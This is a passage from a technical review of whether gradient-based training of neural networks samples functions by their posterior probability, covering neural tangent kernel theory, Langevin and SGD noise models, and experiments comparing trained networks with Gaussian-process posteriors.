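The result assumes that the starting weights are standard normal and that the network itself multiplies them by σ_w/√n. The usual convention, drawing small weights directly, gives the same function prior and therefore the same posterior, but the gradients are different, so the network can train differently. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) show in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* that under the usual convention, with one learning rate for all weights, the first layer and the threshold terms stop learning altogether in the infinite-width limit.

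The NTK has its own recursion. It starts at Θ⁰ = K⁰ and continues as

Θ^l(x, x′) = K^l(x, x′) + Θ^(l−1)(x, x′) × σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)],

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. The first term is the contribution of the last layer's weights and the second that of all the weights below. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, so the average in the second term is just the probability that u and u′ are both positive. In the example with one hidden layer and perpendicular inputs, Θ(x, x) = 1 + 1 × 2 × ½ = 2, while Θ(x, x′) = 0.32 + 0 × 2 × ¼ = 0.32. The lower layer doubles the diagonal entry and leaves the other unchanged, so Θ is not a multiple of K. This small discrepancy turns out to decide whether training samples the posterior.

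With Θ constant, the equation for the training outputs is linear and has the solution

f_t(X) = y + e^(−Θ(X,X)t) (f_0(X) − y).

The errors decay exponentially, fastest for the patterns of error with the largest eigenvalues of Θ(X, X). For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found a first eigenvalue of 0.0457, whose pattern is almost constant across the digits, and a second of 0.00108. Error in the second pattern therefore takes about 42 times as long to decay. If training stops early, the network has learned mostly the patterns with large eigenvalues.

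To find the output at any other input, add up its changes over the whole of training. The integral of e^(−Θ(X,X)t) over all time is Θ(X, X)⁻¹, which gives

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f_0(X)).

The trained function is the starting function plus a correction for its errors on the training set. The correction uses the inverse of the neural tangent kernel matrix for the training inputs. Jacot and colleagues proved that this inverse exists if the inputs are distinct and have equal norm, the network has at least one hidden layer, and the activation function φ is not a polynomial.

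### The distribution over random starts

The only random ingredient in the formula is the starting function f_0, a Gaussian process with kernel K. Write q(x) for the row of coefficients Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹. The trained output is then q(x)y plus a leftover, f_0(x) − q(x)f_0(X), which is normal with mean zero. Over random starts, Lee, Xiao and colleagues therefore obtained

mean q(x) y,

variance K(x, x) − 2 q(x) K(X, x) + q(x) K(X, X) q(x)ᵀ.

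(ᵀ turns the row into a column.) The covariance between two inputs has the same form. K describes how the starting functions vary, and Θ describes how corrections spread from the training inputs to other inputs.

To test the formula, they trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples. Along a line between two training inputs, the mean and variance of the networks' outputs followed the prediction throughout training. The NNGP posterior was similar but noticeably different. Much narrower networks can also come close to the infinite-width limit. Jacot and colleagues fitted four points on a circle from ten random starts, and the distribution at a width of 50 already resembled the limit.

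At finite width, the initial gradients are random too, so two networks that start with the same function can still end at different solutions. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, calculated that this adds variance in proportion to 1/width. They proved the scaling for one hidden layer and observed it in deeper networks trained on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR10.

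Both kernels depend on the initialisation prior, so changing the prior changes which solution training reaches, even when every network fits the data. In *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi (2019) used the formulas to test different variances of the starting weights on an artificial dataset with 30 input values. The training loss went to zero in every case. The networks underfitted with the largest variance and overfitted with smaller ones, meaning that stopping early would have lowered the test loss. For one activation function, the S-shaped erf, the final test loss diverged as the variance fell. When the task was to separate odd from even MNIST digits, erf networks again overfitted at low variance but ReLU networks did not, so no single scale is best for every architecture and task.

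### When training samples the posterior

Replacing Θ with K in the mean and variance above gives the mean and variance of the NNGP posterior. Any constant multiple of K gives the same result, because the constant cancels in q(x). If only the last layer is trained, Θ is exactly K or a constant multiple of K, because the lower layers contribute nothing to Θ. Each run from a new random start is then a draw from the NNGP posterior, so P_OPT equals P_B.

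Training all the layers does not generally have this property. Lee, Xiao and colleagues point out that the resulting distribution is not the posterior of any probabilistic model, except possibly when K and Θ are proportional. They are proportional if the activation function is the identity and there are no threshold terms, so that the network computes a linear function. The distribution's mean is what Bayes' rule would give for a prior with kernel Θ, as Jacot and colleagues noted, but the functions at initialisation have kernel K.

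The formulas also imply that full training never gives a narrower distribution than the NNGP posterior at any input. The variance after training is the mean squared error of predicting f_0(x) from f_0(X) with the coefficients q(x). The coefficients K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ minimise this error, and the minimum is the posterior variance.

### Two weights with unequal priors

The same mismatch arises even in a linear model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the weights start from independent normal distributions with mean zero and variances 1 and 4, and the only training example is x = (1, 1) with y = 1. Every solution lies on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1.

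In the posterior mean, the weight with the wider prior contributes most of the sum. The sum w₁ + w₂ has prior variance 5, and its covariance with w₁ is 1. Conditioning on w₁ + w₂ = 1 moves the mean of w₁ from 0 to 1/5 = 0.2 and reduces its variance from 1 to 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

Gradient descent, as in the earlier example with w₁ + w₂ = 2, changes each weight by half the initial error, so w₁ ends at

w₁ + ½(1 − w₁ − w₂) = ½ + ½(w₁ − w₂).

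Under gradient descent, the final value of w₁ has mean 0.5 and variance (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. It is above 1 in about 33% of runs, compared with about 19% for guess and check. When the prior variances both equal v, the two methods again give exactly the same distribution for w₁, with mean 0.5 and variance v/2.

In the two-weight model, P_OPT and P_B differ because gradient descent converges to the nearest minimum under a distance that ignores the prior. In the one-weight network, they differed because the position of a peak between two valleys decided the outcome. The two-weight model has a single valley with a flat floor, and training never gets stuck. The two distributions agree if w₂ has four times the learning rate of w₁, since w₂ then takes four fifths of the correction and w₁ ends with mean 0.2 and variance 0.8. In a linear model, learning rates proportional to the prior variances always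 recover the posterior.

Θ differs from K even though the scaling that Jacot and colleagues use gives all the weights of a network equal prior variance. In a linear model, the starting output is the gradient multiplied by the starting weights, so the kernel of the starting functions is Θ when the variances are equal. In a deep network, the kernel of the starting functions is K, which is only the last layer's contribution to Θ, even though every layer is trained.

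### Adding the missing randomness

In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) proposed supplying the missing variance, Θ − K, by adding a random function of x to the network's output and keeping it fixed during training. To build this function, their method draws a second, independent set of random weights, sets those of the last layer to zero, and multiplies the result by the gradient of the network at its starting weights. In the infinite-width limit, the added function has kernel Θ − K and is independent of f_0, so the combined starting function has kernel Θ. Training then gives exact draws from a posterior, with very little extra computation.

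In the ReLU example, a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer has learned the output 1 at x. The table shows how each choice affects its output at the perpendicular input x′.

| Procedure | Mean at x′ | Variance at x′ |
|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior, or training the last layer only | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Training all layers | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Training all layers with the added random function | 0.16 | 1.95 |

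The variances of the first two procedures are nearly equal, but the means differ by a factor of two. The third procedure has a much larger variance. He and colleagues proved that their ensembles always have the larger variance, and they regard that as an advantage because the spread of an ensemble, a group of networks trained from different seeds, serves as a measure of uncertainty. The repair is of limited help to the volume hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns volume under the network's own initialisation prior, with kernel K, while the repaired network samples a posterior based on a different prior, chosen to fit the behaviour of gradient descent.

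*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to random network distillation, a measure of uncertainty that takes less computation than an ensemble. The method trains one network to match the outputs of another whose random weights stay fixed. The error is small near the training inputs and large elsewhere, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar input. At infinite width, half the expected squared error exactly equals the variance of an ordinary ensemble, because the difference between the two networks starts as a random function with kernel 2K and training drives it to zero on the training inputs by the same linear equation as before. With an ordinary random target, the error therefore measures the spread of P_OPT. To make it match a Bayesian posterior, Zanger and colleagues had to construct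 a special target function, just as He and colleagues had to modify the network.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues interpret the function trained from one fixed start as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ and the starting function as its prior mean. Penalising the squared distance between the final and starting weights has the same effect on this mean as assuming noise in the training outputs. Even with this penalty, the covariance of the trained functions over random starts is not a posterior covariance.

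### The error left by the starting function

The leftover term f_0(x) − q(x)f_0(X) is zero at the training inputs but generally not elsewhere. It contains no information about the task. It remains in a single network however long training continues, but averaging over many seeds removes it.

Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out how much harm it does. Training depends only on the difference between the network and its target. A network that starts at f_0 and learns the target f* therefore makes the same error as one that starts at zero and learns f* − f_0. Even if f* is very smooth, f_0 is rough by the standards of the NTK, and the rougher the target, the more data the network needs. With n training examples and inputs of dimension d, the squared error of a ReLU network shrinks no faster than

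n^(−3/(d+3)).

Chen and colleagues proved this lower bound for noisy data with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and it holds even if training stops early. At this rate, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data for d = 5 and 20 times as much for d = 10. For d = 784, as with MNIST images, it would take about 10^79 times as much.

A mirrored start avoids the problem. Two copies of the network start with identical weights, and the output is their difference divided by √2, so it is zero everywhere before training. The copies still have random gradients and learn normally. In experiments with d = 5 and d = 10 and a smooth target, the error of mirrored networks fell faster than the error of ordinary ones as the amount of data grew.

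The calculation is too pessimistic for real images. Chen and colleagues estimated that the target functions of MNIST, CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures) are far smoother than f_0. Under the theory, an ordinary random start should therefore ruin a network's performance on these datasets, but networks with such starts do well on them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the NTK may not fully explain why neural networks perform well. This mismatch is good evidence that something outside the theory matters in high dimensions, although a bound on the rate for large n does not by itself predict the error at any particular n.

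### What the limit leaves out

The most important omission from these results is change in the network's internal features, meaning what its hidden units respond to. At infinite width, each hidden unit's response barely changes during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues note that the trained network can be viewed as a linear model on a fixed set of random features, which are the gradients at the start of training. Researchers call this lazy training. A finite network can instead develop hidden units that respond to edges or textures because detecting them helps with the task.

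The NNGP posterior has the same limitation. Matthews and colleagues warn that a network that behaves as a Gaussian process lacks a hierarchical representation, in which later layers build on features from earlier ones. The exact comparison is therefore between a P_OPT and a P_B that both lack feature learning, so it cannot show whether feature learning would bring them closer together or move them further apart. Zanger and colleagues give an example of what is lost, which is that the outputs of an infinitely wide network remain statistically independent throughout training even though they share every hidden layer. Training such a network to recognise an animal's species from a photograph would not help it learn to estimate the animal's age.

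The limit also requires particular training conditions. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists an infinitesimal learning rate, unlimited training time and weights that stay close to their starting values. Squared error gives the outputs a fixed target, but some outputs keep growing under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Lee, Xiao and colleagues found that with this loss the linear approximation could become much worse late in training. The approximation's error also grew with the size of the dataset, so a network wide enough for 128 examples may be too narrow for 50,000.

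Some large networks nevertheless stay close to their linear approximations. Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, and its outputs and accuracy closely tracked those of its linear version. Whether the infinite network performs as well as the finite one depends on the architecture. Lee, Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which many fully connected networks performed no worse at infinite width, but convolutional networks without pooling (a step that merges neighbouring positions) did.

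## When noisy training samples solutions by volume

In the infinite-width results, a run without noise keeps a permanent trace of its starting function. Small random noise during training could erase such traces if it keeps moving the weights from one valley of the loss to another. Where training stops may then no longer depend on the valley where it started, and the time the weights spend in each valley could reflect that valley's volume.

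### Langevin dynamics

The cleanest version of this idea is Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with noise of equal strength in every direction:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η ∇L(θ_{t−1}) + √(2ηT) ξ_t.

Here ξ_t is a list of independent standard normal numbers, and T, the temperature, sets the strength of the noise. Imagine a great many runs as a cloud of points in weight space with density p(θ). For small steps, the slope of the loss produces a flow −p∇L, and the noise produces a flow −T∇p from crowded to empty places. The cloud stops changing when the two flows cancel everywhere:

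p∇L + T∇p = 0, which gives p(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/T).

This stationary density does not depend on the starting weights, so it does not include the initialisation prior. A prior enters only through weight decay, which adds a penalty (γ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. The penalty multiplies the density by exp(−γ‖θ‖²/2T), which is a normal prior with variance T/γ, as *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows. Sampling the posterior under the initialisation prior would require choosing γ so that T/γ equals the variance of the starting weights. Without weight decay, a network has no stationary density if its loss stays flat indefinitely in some directions, because the weights drift away along them.

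To find the weight of a single minimum, approximate the loss around it by L_i + ½ Σ h_j x_j², where x_j is the distance along the j-th of d perpendicular directions and h_j the curvature in that direction. Integrating the density gives

weight of minimum i ∝ exp(−L_i/T) × Π_j √(2πT/h_j).

The first factor favours deep minima and the second favours wide ones. Suppose two minima in ten dimensions are equally deep, but one has curvature 1 in every direction and the other has curvature 4. Each direction contributes a factor of √4 = 2, so the flat minimum has 2^10 = 1,024 times the probability of the sharp one, and the weights spend 99.9% of their time there. The volumes of the low-loss regions have the same ratio, because the points with loss less than c above a minimum of curvature h form a ball of radius √(2c/h). The sharp minimum would have to be deeper by about 6.9T to be equally probable.

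Langevin dynamics would also change the outcome in the one-weight network, provided that walls keep the weight between −1 and 1. If it ran forever and the noise were then reduced to zero, it would end at function A with probability 20%, like guess and check. Reducing the noise to zero before running forever would give 55%, like gradient descent. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the order of these two limits matters for training in general. A real run has some noise and a limited number of steps, and could be close to either result.

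### The case for SGD as a sampler

SGD gets its noise from the random choice of batches. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) analysed SGD with a constant learning rate near a minimum. The gradient of a batch is an average over b random examples, so by the central limit theorem its error is roughly normal, with covariance C/b, where C is the covariance for single examples. They also assumed that C barely changes near the minimum, that the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and that the loss is quadratic there. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures. The weights then settle into a normal distribution around the minimum, and its covariance Σ satisfies

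ΣH + HΣ = (η/b) C.

If C is a multiple of the identity matrix, Σ is a multiple of H⁻¹, as in Langevin dynamics with a temperature proportional to η/b. For any other C, Mandt and colleagues had to tune the learning rate, the batch size and a matrix that rescales the gradient to bring the distribution as close as possible to the posterior. Their result applies to a tuned algorithm near one minimum. They note that the time to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it.

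Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the idea to the choice between minima. They started from the Bayesian evidence, the average probability that weights drawn from the prior give to the training labels. A minimum with penalised loss L₀, summed over the training set, contributes roughly

exp(−L₀ − ½ Σ_j ln(h_j/γ)).

The "Occam factor" is the part of the evidence that depends on curvature, and is roughly the fraction of prior volume that fits the data. It differs by a factor of 1,024 between the two minima in the ten-dimensional example. Smith and Le proposed that batch noise drives SGD towards minima with large evidence. With n training examples, the strength of the noise is about ηn/b. Too little noise would leave the weights in narrow minima and too much would keep them out of deep ones, so test accuracy should peak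 at a batch size proportional to ηn.

Smith and Le trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images and found such a peak. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude and, in further tests, to the size of the training set above about 20,000 images. These results are good evidence that noise affects where training ends and that ηn/b measures its strength, but weak evidence for sampling by volume, because any preference for flat minima that grows with the noise could produce the same peak. Smith and Le acknowledge that batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and appeal to earlier experiments in which it had similar effects.

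Thermodynamic accounts of SGD remain popular. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises U − TS, where U is the expected training loss, S the entropy of the weight distribution and T a temperature that rises with the learning rate. For fixed T, the density exp(−L/T) minimises U − TS. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) still treats SGD's equilibrium as a posterior with an adjusted temperature, assuming that steps and batches are small and that C varies slowly. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) obtains explicit formulas for networks whose loss is unchanged by rescaling all the weights, but only after assuming that the noise is equally strong in all directions.

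### Noise that depends on direction and place

Assuming equal noise in every direction makes a large difference even in a single valley. An example is the earlier quadratic loss with curvatures 1 and 4, an instance of Scherlis and Belrose's counterexample to exact posterior sampling. After one unit of time under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps and no noise, the standard deviations in the two directions have a ratio of e³ to 1. Under Langevin dynamics they settle at √T and √(T/4), a ratio of 2 to 1. If the noise is instead proportional to the curvature, Mandt and colleagues' equation makes the covariance Σ a multiple of the identity, so the two standard deviations are equal.

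| Training procedure | Spread in the shallow direction relative to the steep one |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow, time 1 | about 20 |
| Langevin dynamics, long run | 2 |
| Noise proportional to curvature, long run | 1 |

Gradient flow does not change the starting distribution along directions with zero curvature. A network with many such directions can therefore keep much of its initialisation prior even if training has no noise.

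Measurements on a language model resemble the last row of the table. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6.6 million weights, then started 50 separate SGD runs from the same trained weights. Along the 20 steepest directions, the runs stopped spreading at about the same variance whatever the curvature. Noise of equal strength in every direction would have made the variance inversely proportional to the curvature. In a smaller model, whose exact Hessian they could compute, the runs kept spreading along nearly flat directions until the experiment ended. SGD had no stationary distribution there to compare with a posterior.

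The strength of the noise also varies across weight space, and this affects which minima are favoured. In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) proved that for small step sizes η, the long-run probability of finding the weights near minimum i is roughly proportional to exp(−E_i/η). If the noise is normal with the same variance σ² everywhere, the energy E_i is 2L_i/σ², where L_i is the loss at the minimum, as in Langevin dynamics. In general, E_i also depends on the noise along the routes between minima, and the minimum with the lowest energy need not have the lowest loss. Volume does not appear in the formula. A volume ratio of 1,024 between two minima with equal energies falls within the theorem's margin of error. If the energies differ, the ratio of the exponential factors outweighs any fixed volume ratio once η is small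 enough.

This theorem assumes that noise acts in every direction at every point, which is false for a network trained to zero squared error. The gradient is then zero on each training example, and therefore on every batch, so the weights stop moving. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) analysed this effect in networks without activation functions. When the labels contained no random errors, the long-run distribution of each pattern the network learned shrank to the single value that gradient flow reaches. When the labels contained random errors, the distribution was approximately of the form exp(−L/T). So if a network can fit its data exactly, SGD's own noise may not move it away from the first perfect solution it reaches.

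### A stationary distribution with zero volume

Even noise that persists throughout training can produce a distribution very unlike the posterior. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied a model with two weights, u and w, and the loss (uwx − y)². Doubling u and halving w leaves the output unchanged, and every ReLU unit has the same symmetry between its incoming and outgoing weights.

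The quantity u² − w² stays constant under gradient flow and spreads without limit under Langevin noise. Under SGD it shrinks towards zero at a rate proportional to η/b, so the weights end up on the lines u = w and u = −w. These lines have zero area in the plane, but the posterior gives positive density to every point, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between SGD's final distribution and the posterior is infinite. Weaker noise only delays this outcome, as long as it does not vanish.

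Ziyin and colleagues also solved for the distribution of the product uw, and it differs from the posterior too. This second comparison is needed because all points with the same product compute the same function, so a distribution over weights confined to two lines, though infinitely far from the posterior, could in principle still give every function its posterior probability. If x and y are positively correlated, SGD never settles on a negative product, though the posterior gives negative products some probability. If η/b exceeds E[xy]/Var[xy], where E is the average and Var the variance over the data, both weights collapse to zero and the model learns nothing. For standard normal x and y = x + standard normal noise, this happens when η/b is above 1/3. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that SGD is a good Bayesian sampler only at small learning rates. Their full solution covers only simple models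 built from products of weights, but the shrinking of u² − w² follows from the symmetry alone.

### The time needed to mix

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distribution of the weights no longer depends on where training began. Reaching a low loss requires a low temperature T, which lengthens the mixing time. In the ten-dimensional example, the average loss under Langevin dynamics is 5T above the minimum, so keeping this excess down to 0.01 requires T = 0.002. The time to cross a barrier of height Δ grows as exp(Δ/T). At this temperature, a barrier only 0.1 high multiplies that time by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

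Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, proved a similar law for SGD. The expected number of steps to the global minimum is roughly exp(E/η), where η is the step size and E reflects the hardest obstacle a run may meet, even one off the direct route. Halving the step size therefore roughly squares the expected number of steps. They tested the law on a function of two variables with three valleys, using 500 runs for each step size. Some runs that started in the middle valley fell into the wrong outer valley, and the time they took to climb back out accounted for most of the average.

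Large networks may have fewer such barriers, since paths of low loss connect many of their solutions. But the weights seem to move slowly along those paths. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, measured how far the weights of trained networks moved as SGD continued. In ordinary diffusion, the distance grows with time t as t^0.5. For one small language model it grew as t^0.33, so doubling the distance took about eight times as long, instead of four times. For the image network ResNet18 the fitted exponent was 0.004, so ten times as many steps would add about 1% to the distance.

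Hennick and De Baerdemacker nevertheless see a link to the posterior. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some low-loss regions are harder to spread through than others. If SGD reaches a local steady state, its distribution over solutions is, in their theory, a posterior whose temperature depends on how accessible each region is. They trained many small networks to separate two crescents of points, sorted the solutions into clusters and compared the frequencies with those from a Langevin sampler. SGD favoured one cluster more than the sampler did. After a correction for accessibility the two distributions nearly matched, but they chose a length scale in the correction by checking how well theory and data agreed. The raw frequencies are more informative about volume, and they differed from the posterior even on this toy problem.

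### Runs of realistic length

Noise may change little in runs of ordinary length. Corlouer and colleagues found that their linear networks learned each pattern more slowly with noise, but in the same order. They also cite experiments on convolutional networks and transformers in which switching from high to low noise led to the same solution as using low noise throughout. Those networks saw fresh data at every step, whereas Smith and Le trained repeatedly on the same 1,000 images and found that the amount of noise did affect test accuracy.

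The Langevin argument still supports the weaker claim that noise can push weights out of narrow minima more easily than out of wide ones, especially if the noise is stronger in steep directions. This can happen long before a run reaches equilibrium, but it does not determine the odds between two solutions, which still depend on the starting weights. So if ordinary training runs reach functions in proportion to their posterior probabilities, equilibrium is probably not the reason. A more plausible explanation is that the basins of attraction happen to be roughly proportional in size to the low-loss regions inside them.

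## Training many networks and counting the functions they find

The most direct test of whether training favours functions with large volume is to train the same network from many random starts, count how often each function comes up, and compare the counts with the posterior. Mingard and colleagues did this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* and found that the two roughly matched.

### How the counting works

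Each experiment uses a fixed training set and a fixed test set, and the test set usually has 100 images with two possible labels. A function is the string of labels a network gives to the test images. Mingard and colleagues trained a network until it made no training errors, recorded its string and started again from new random weights, usually between 10^4 and 10^6 times. The share of runs that end in a given string is an estimate of P_OPT(f|S).

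The test set has to be small, or every run would produce a new function. If the most common labelling of 100 images has a probability of 10%, and errors on different images are independent, then the most common labelling of 10,000 similar images has a probability of about 10^−100.

These networks are too large for guess and check, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior using the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), the networks' infinitely wide counterpart. For squared error, they encoded the labels as −1 and 1, conditioned the NNGP on these training targets, drew outputs for the test images and kept only the signs. For cross-entropy, they required only that the training outputs have the right signs. That posterior has no exact formula, so they used expectation propagation, which approximates it with a normal distribution.

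Expectation propagation can estimate the probability of any labelling, however rare, but its absolute values are unreliable. Mingard and colleagues scaled the estimates so that the probabilities of the functions they had found added up to one, multiplying them by 3.59 for MNIST, 97 for a small set of radar measurements and 115,000 for film reviews. The results for squared error therefore deserve more weight.

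### Odd and even digits

In the main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs learned to separate odd from even digits using 10,000 MNIST images. Mingard and colleagues compared a million SGD runs on squared error with a million posterior draws, counting each labelling of the 100 test images as a function. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, such functions, but the same few tens accounted for 90% of the probability in both distributions. Each function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.96% of the posterior and 97.70% of the SGD runs. The average test error was 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for SGD.

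If all 10^30 labellings were equally likely, the average error would be 50%, and only about one labelling in 10^25 would have three errors or fewer. There is 1 labelling with no errors, 100 with one and 4,950 with two, so for labellings with few errors to dominate the posterior, the probability of each labelling must fall faster with each additional error than the number of labellings grows. Mingard and colleagues checked this by flipping random test labels and estimating the posterior probability of the resulting labellings. The average logarithm of the probability fell almost linearly with the number of errors. The estimates are rough, since they imply a total probability of about 0.1 instead of 1.

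The match across dozens of functions provides far fewer independent confirmations, because the functions are closely related. Errors on different images were nearly independent under both SGD and the posterior, and a few hard images accounted for most of them. Five uncertain images can produce 2^5 = 32 common functions, and two methods that agree on the error rates for those images will also agree on the probabilities of all 32 functions. The experiment therefore mainly shows that SGD and the posterior misclassify the same images at similar rates. Any two competent classifiers would show some of this agreement, because a badly written digit is hard for all of them.

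The NTK had an average error of 1.69%, about the same as the other two methods, but the functions found in a sample of 10^7 from it accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability and 77.5% of the posterior's. The NTK concentrated heavily on one function with two errors. Similar accuracy therefore does not guarantee similar functions, and SGD and the posterior match more closely than their error rates alone would imply.

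Oddly, a finite network resembles the posterior more than it resembles the infinite-width limit of its own training. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the cause is the infinitesimal learning rate that the NTK assumes. The narrower set of functions is consistent with the earlier result that training at infinite width leaves at least as much variance as the posterior. A label changes only when an output crosses zero, so outputs can vary more without producing more functions.

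### Where the match weakens

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on other data and architectures. With Fashion-MNIST split into two groups of clothing, a convolutional network with pooling and the corresponding posterior both produced the same function more than 99% of the time. Under cross-entropy loss, adding pooling to a convolutional network raised the probability of the best common function in both the posterior and the trained networks, so an architectural change that improves the prior can also improve the functions that training finds.

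The overlap was less complete elsewhere. The table gives the share of each distribution that belongs to functions both methods found in the experiments with squared error.

| Task and optimiser | Shared part of posterior | Shared part of training runs | Posterior error | Trained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 99.96% | 97.7% | 1.61% | 1.88% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 54.1% | 77.0% | 5.04% | 5.22% |
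| Radar measurements, Adam | 43.1% | 99.8% | 5.41% | 4.59% |
| MNIST with 20% random labels, SGD | 99.3% | 24.3% | 5.80% | 13.4% |

The film review experiment, which used an LSTM, had only 2,200 training runs, so small samples probably explain part of its low overlap. Training the radar networks produced few functions that were missing from the posterior sample, but more than half of the posterior probability was on functions that training never produced.

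The clearest failure is in the last row, where 20% of the training labels had been randomised. Three quarters of the SGD runs ended in functions that did not appear in the posterior sample, and SGD made more than twice as many test errors as the posterior. With clean labels and the same 50 test images, SGD's error had been slightly lower, at 2.64% against 3.22% for the posterior. The optimiser clearly had a bias of its own on the noisy data, which increased its test error.

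Small training sets also weakened the match. With 1,000 MNIST images instead of 10,000, the functions in the posterior sample accounted for only about 40% of the runs with Adagrad, another variant of SGD. Random interpolating networks are less accurate than trained ones when training examples are few.

Mingard and colleagues attribute these failures to differences in volume that are too small. In the one-weight network, B's low-loss region was only four times as large as A's, and a badly placed peak was enough to make gradient descent favour A. If B's region had been 10^20 times as large, almost no arrangement of peaks would have made gradient descent favour A. Clean labels and plenty of data produce enormous differences in volume between good and bad functions, while noisy labels make the differences smaller.

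They compare this to evolution, where the RNA shapes that appear first tend to be those that the most genetic sequences produce. Evolution does not need to reach equilibrium for this to happen, and neither would training. The argument makes a rough correlation between volumes and the sizes of basins of attraction plausible but does not prove it, and it gives no reason to expect the close match on clean MNIST.

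### Differences between optimisers

Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop are variants of SGD that adapt the step size for each weight. Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with each of the four, using cross-entropy loss. The posterior is the same in every row below, so any differences between rows come from the training procedure.

| Optimiser | Batch size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
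| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times as high | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

At the same batch size, networks trained with RMSprop made fewer than half as many errors as those trained with Adam, because RMSprop reached a few accurate functions more often. The function counts for Adam and Adagrad were very similar, as were those for RMSprop and Adadelta. Changing the batch size can have a similar effect to changing the optimiser, since Adam with batches of 32 had nearly the same counts as RMSprop with batches of 128. With batches of 512, raising Adam's learning rate brought its counts for the common functions close to those for batches of 128.

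Training for 64 more passes after the first perfect fit lowered Adam's error from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought the counts closer to the posterior, but changing the optimiser made more difference. Small batches helped with cross-entropy and large ones helped with squared error, so these results don't give a simple rule for choosing a batch size.

### Comparisons on a small Boolean network

Valle Pérez and colleagues had made a similar comparison on their network with seven binary inputs. They trained it on 118 of the 128 possible inputs, averaged the probability of each function over many training sets, and compared the result with the Gaussian process. Plain SGD did not reach zero error, so they used Adam and a variant of SGD that concentrates on misclassified examples.

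The probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter, when the prior's scales for the random weights and biases were σ_w = σ_b = 10. When both scales were 1, the correlation was much worse. Because the match depends on the assumed prior, it would be stronger evidence if the scales had been chosen in advance to match the starting weights. The comparison also relied on expectation propagation, which Valle Pérez and colleagues thought overestimated probabilities but Mingard and colleagues later found underestimated them.

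Mingard and colleagues avoided both the infinite-width approximation and expectation propagation by using guess and check on the same architecture. They drew 10^10 weight settings and kept those that fitted 32 of the 128 inputs. For all seven target functions they tried, SGD found functions with probabilities of the same order as guess and check. With cross-entropy, SGD was about twice as likely as guess and check to find the most probable function. A factor of two is small on a logarithmic scale, but it can noticeably change the average error if the function is already common. The targets had to be fairly simple for enough random draws to fit the training data, so the experiment tested the cases in which the prior helps most.

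### Is SGD a minor source of bias?

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior, not SGD, is the main reason overparameterised networks generalise. They separate the question of why networks generalise at all from why some training settings work better than others. The evidence for their answer to the first question is strong on clean MNIST, where the prior and the training data alone reduce the error from 50% to about 2%, and the choice of optimiser changes it by about a percentage point. The optimiser matters a good deal for the second question, because that percentage point can be half of the remaining errors.

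The tasks were easy, however. All had two classes, and most of the trained networks had errors below 6%. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may have more influence on harder problems. The results with noisy labels and with 1,000 training images support this possibility.

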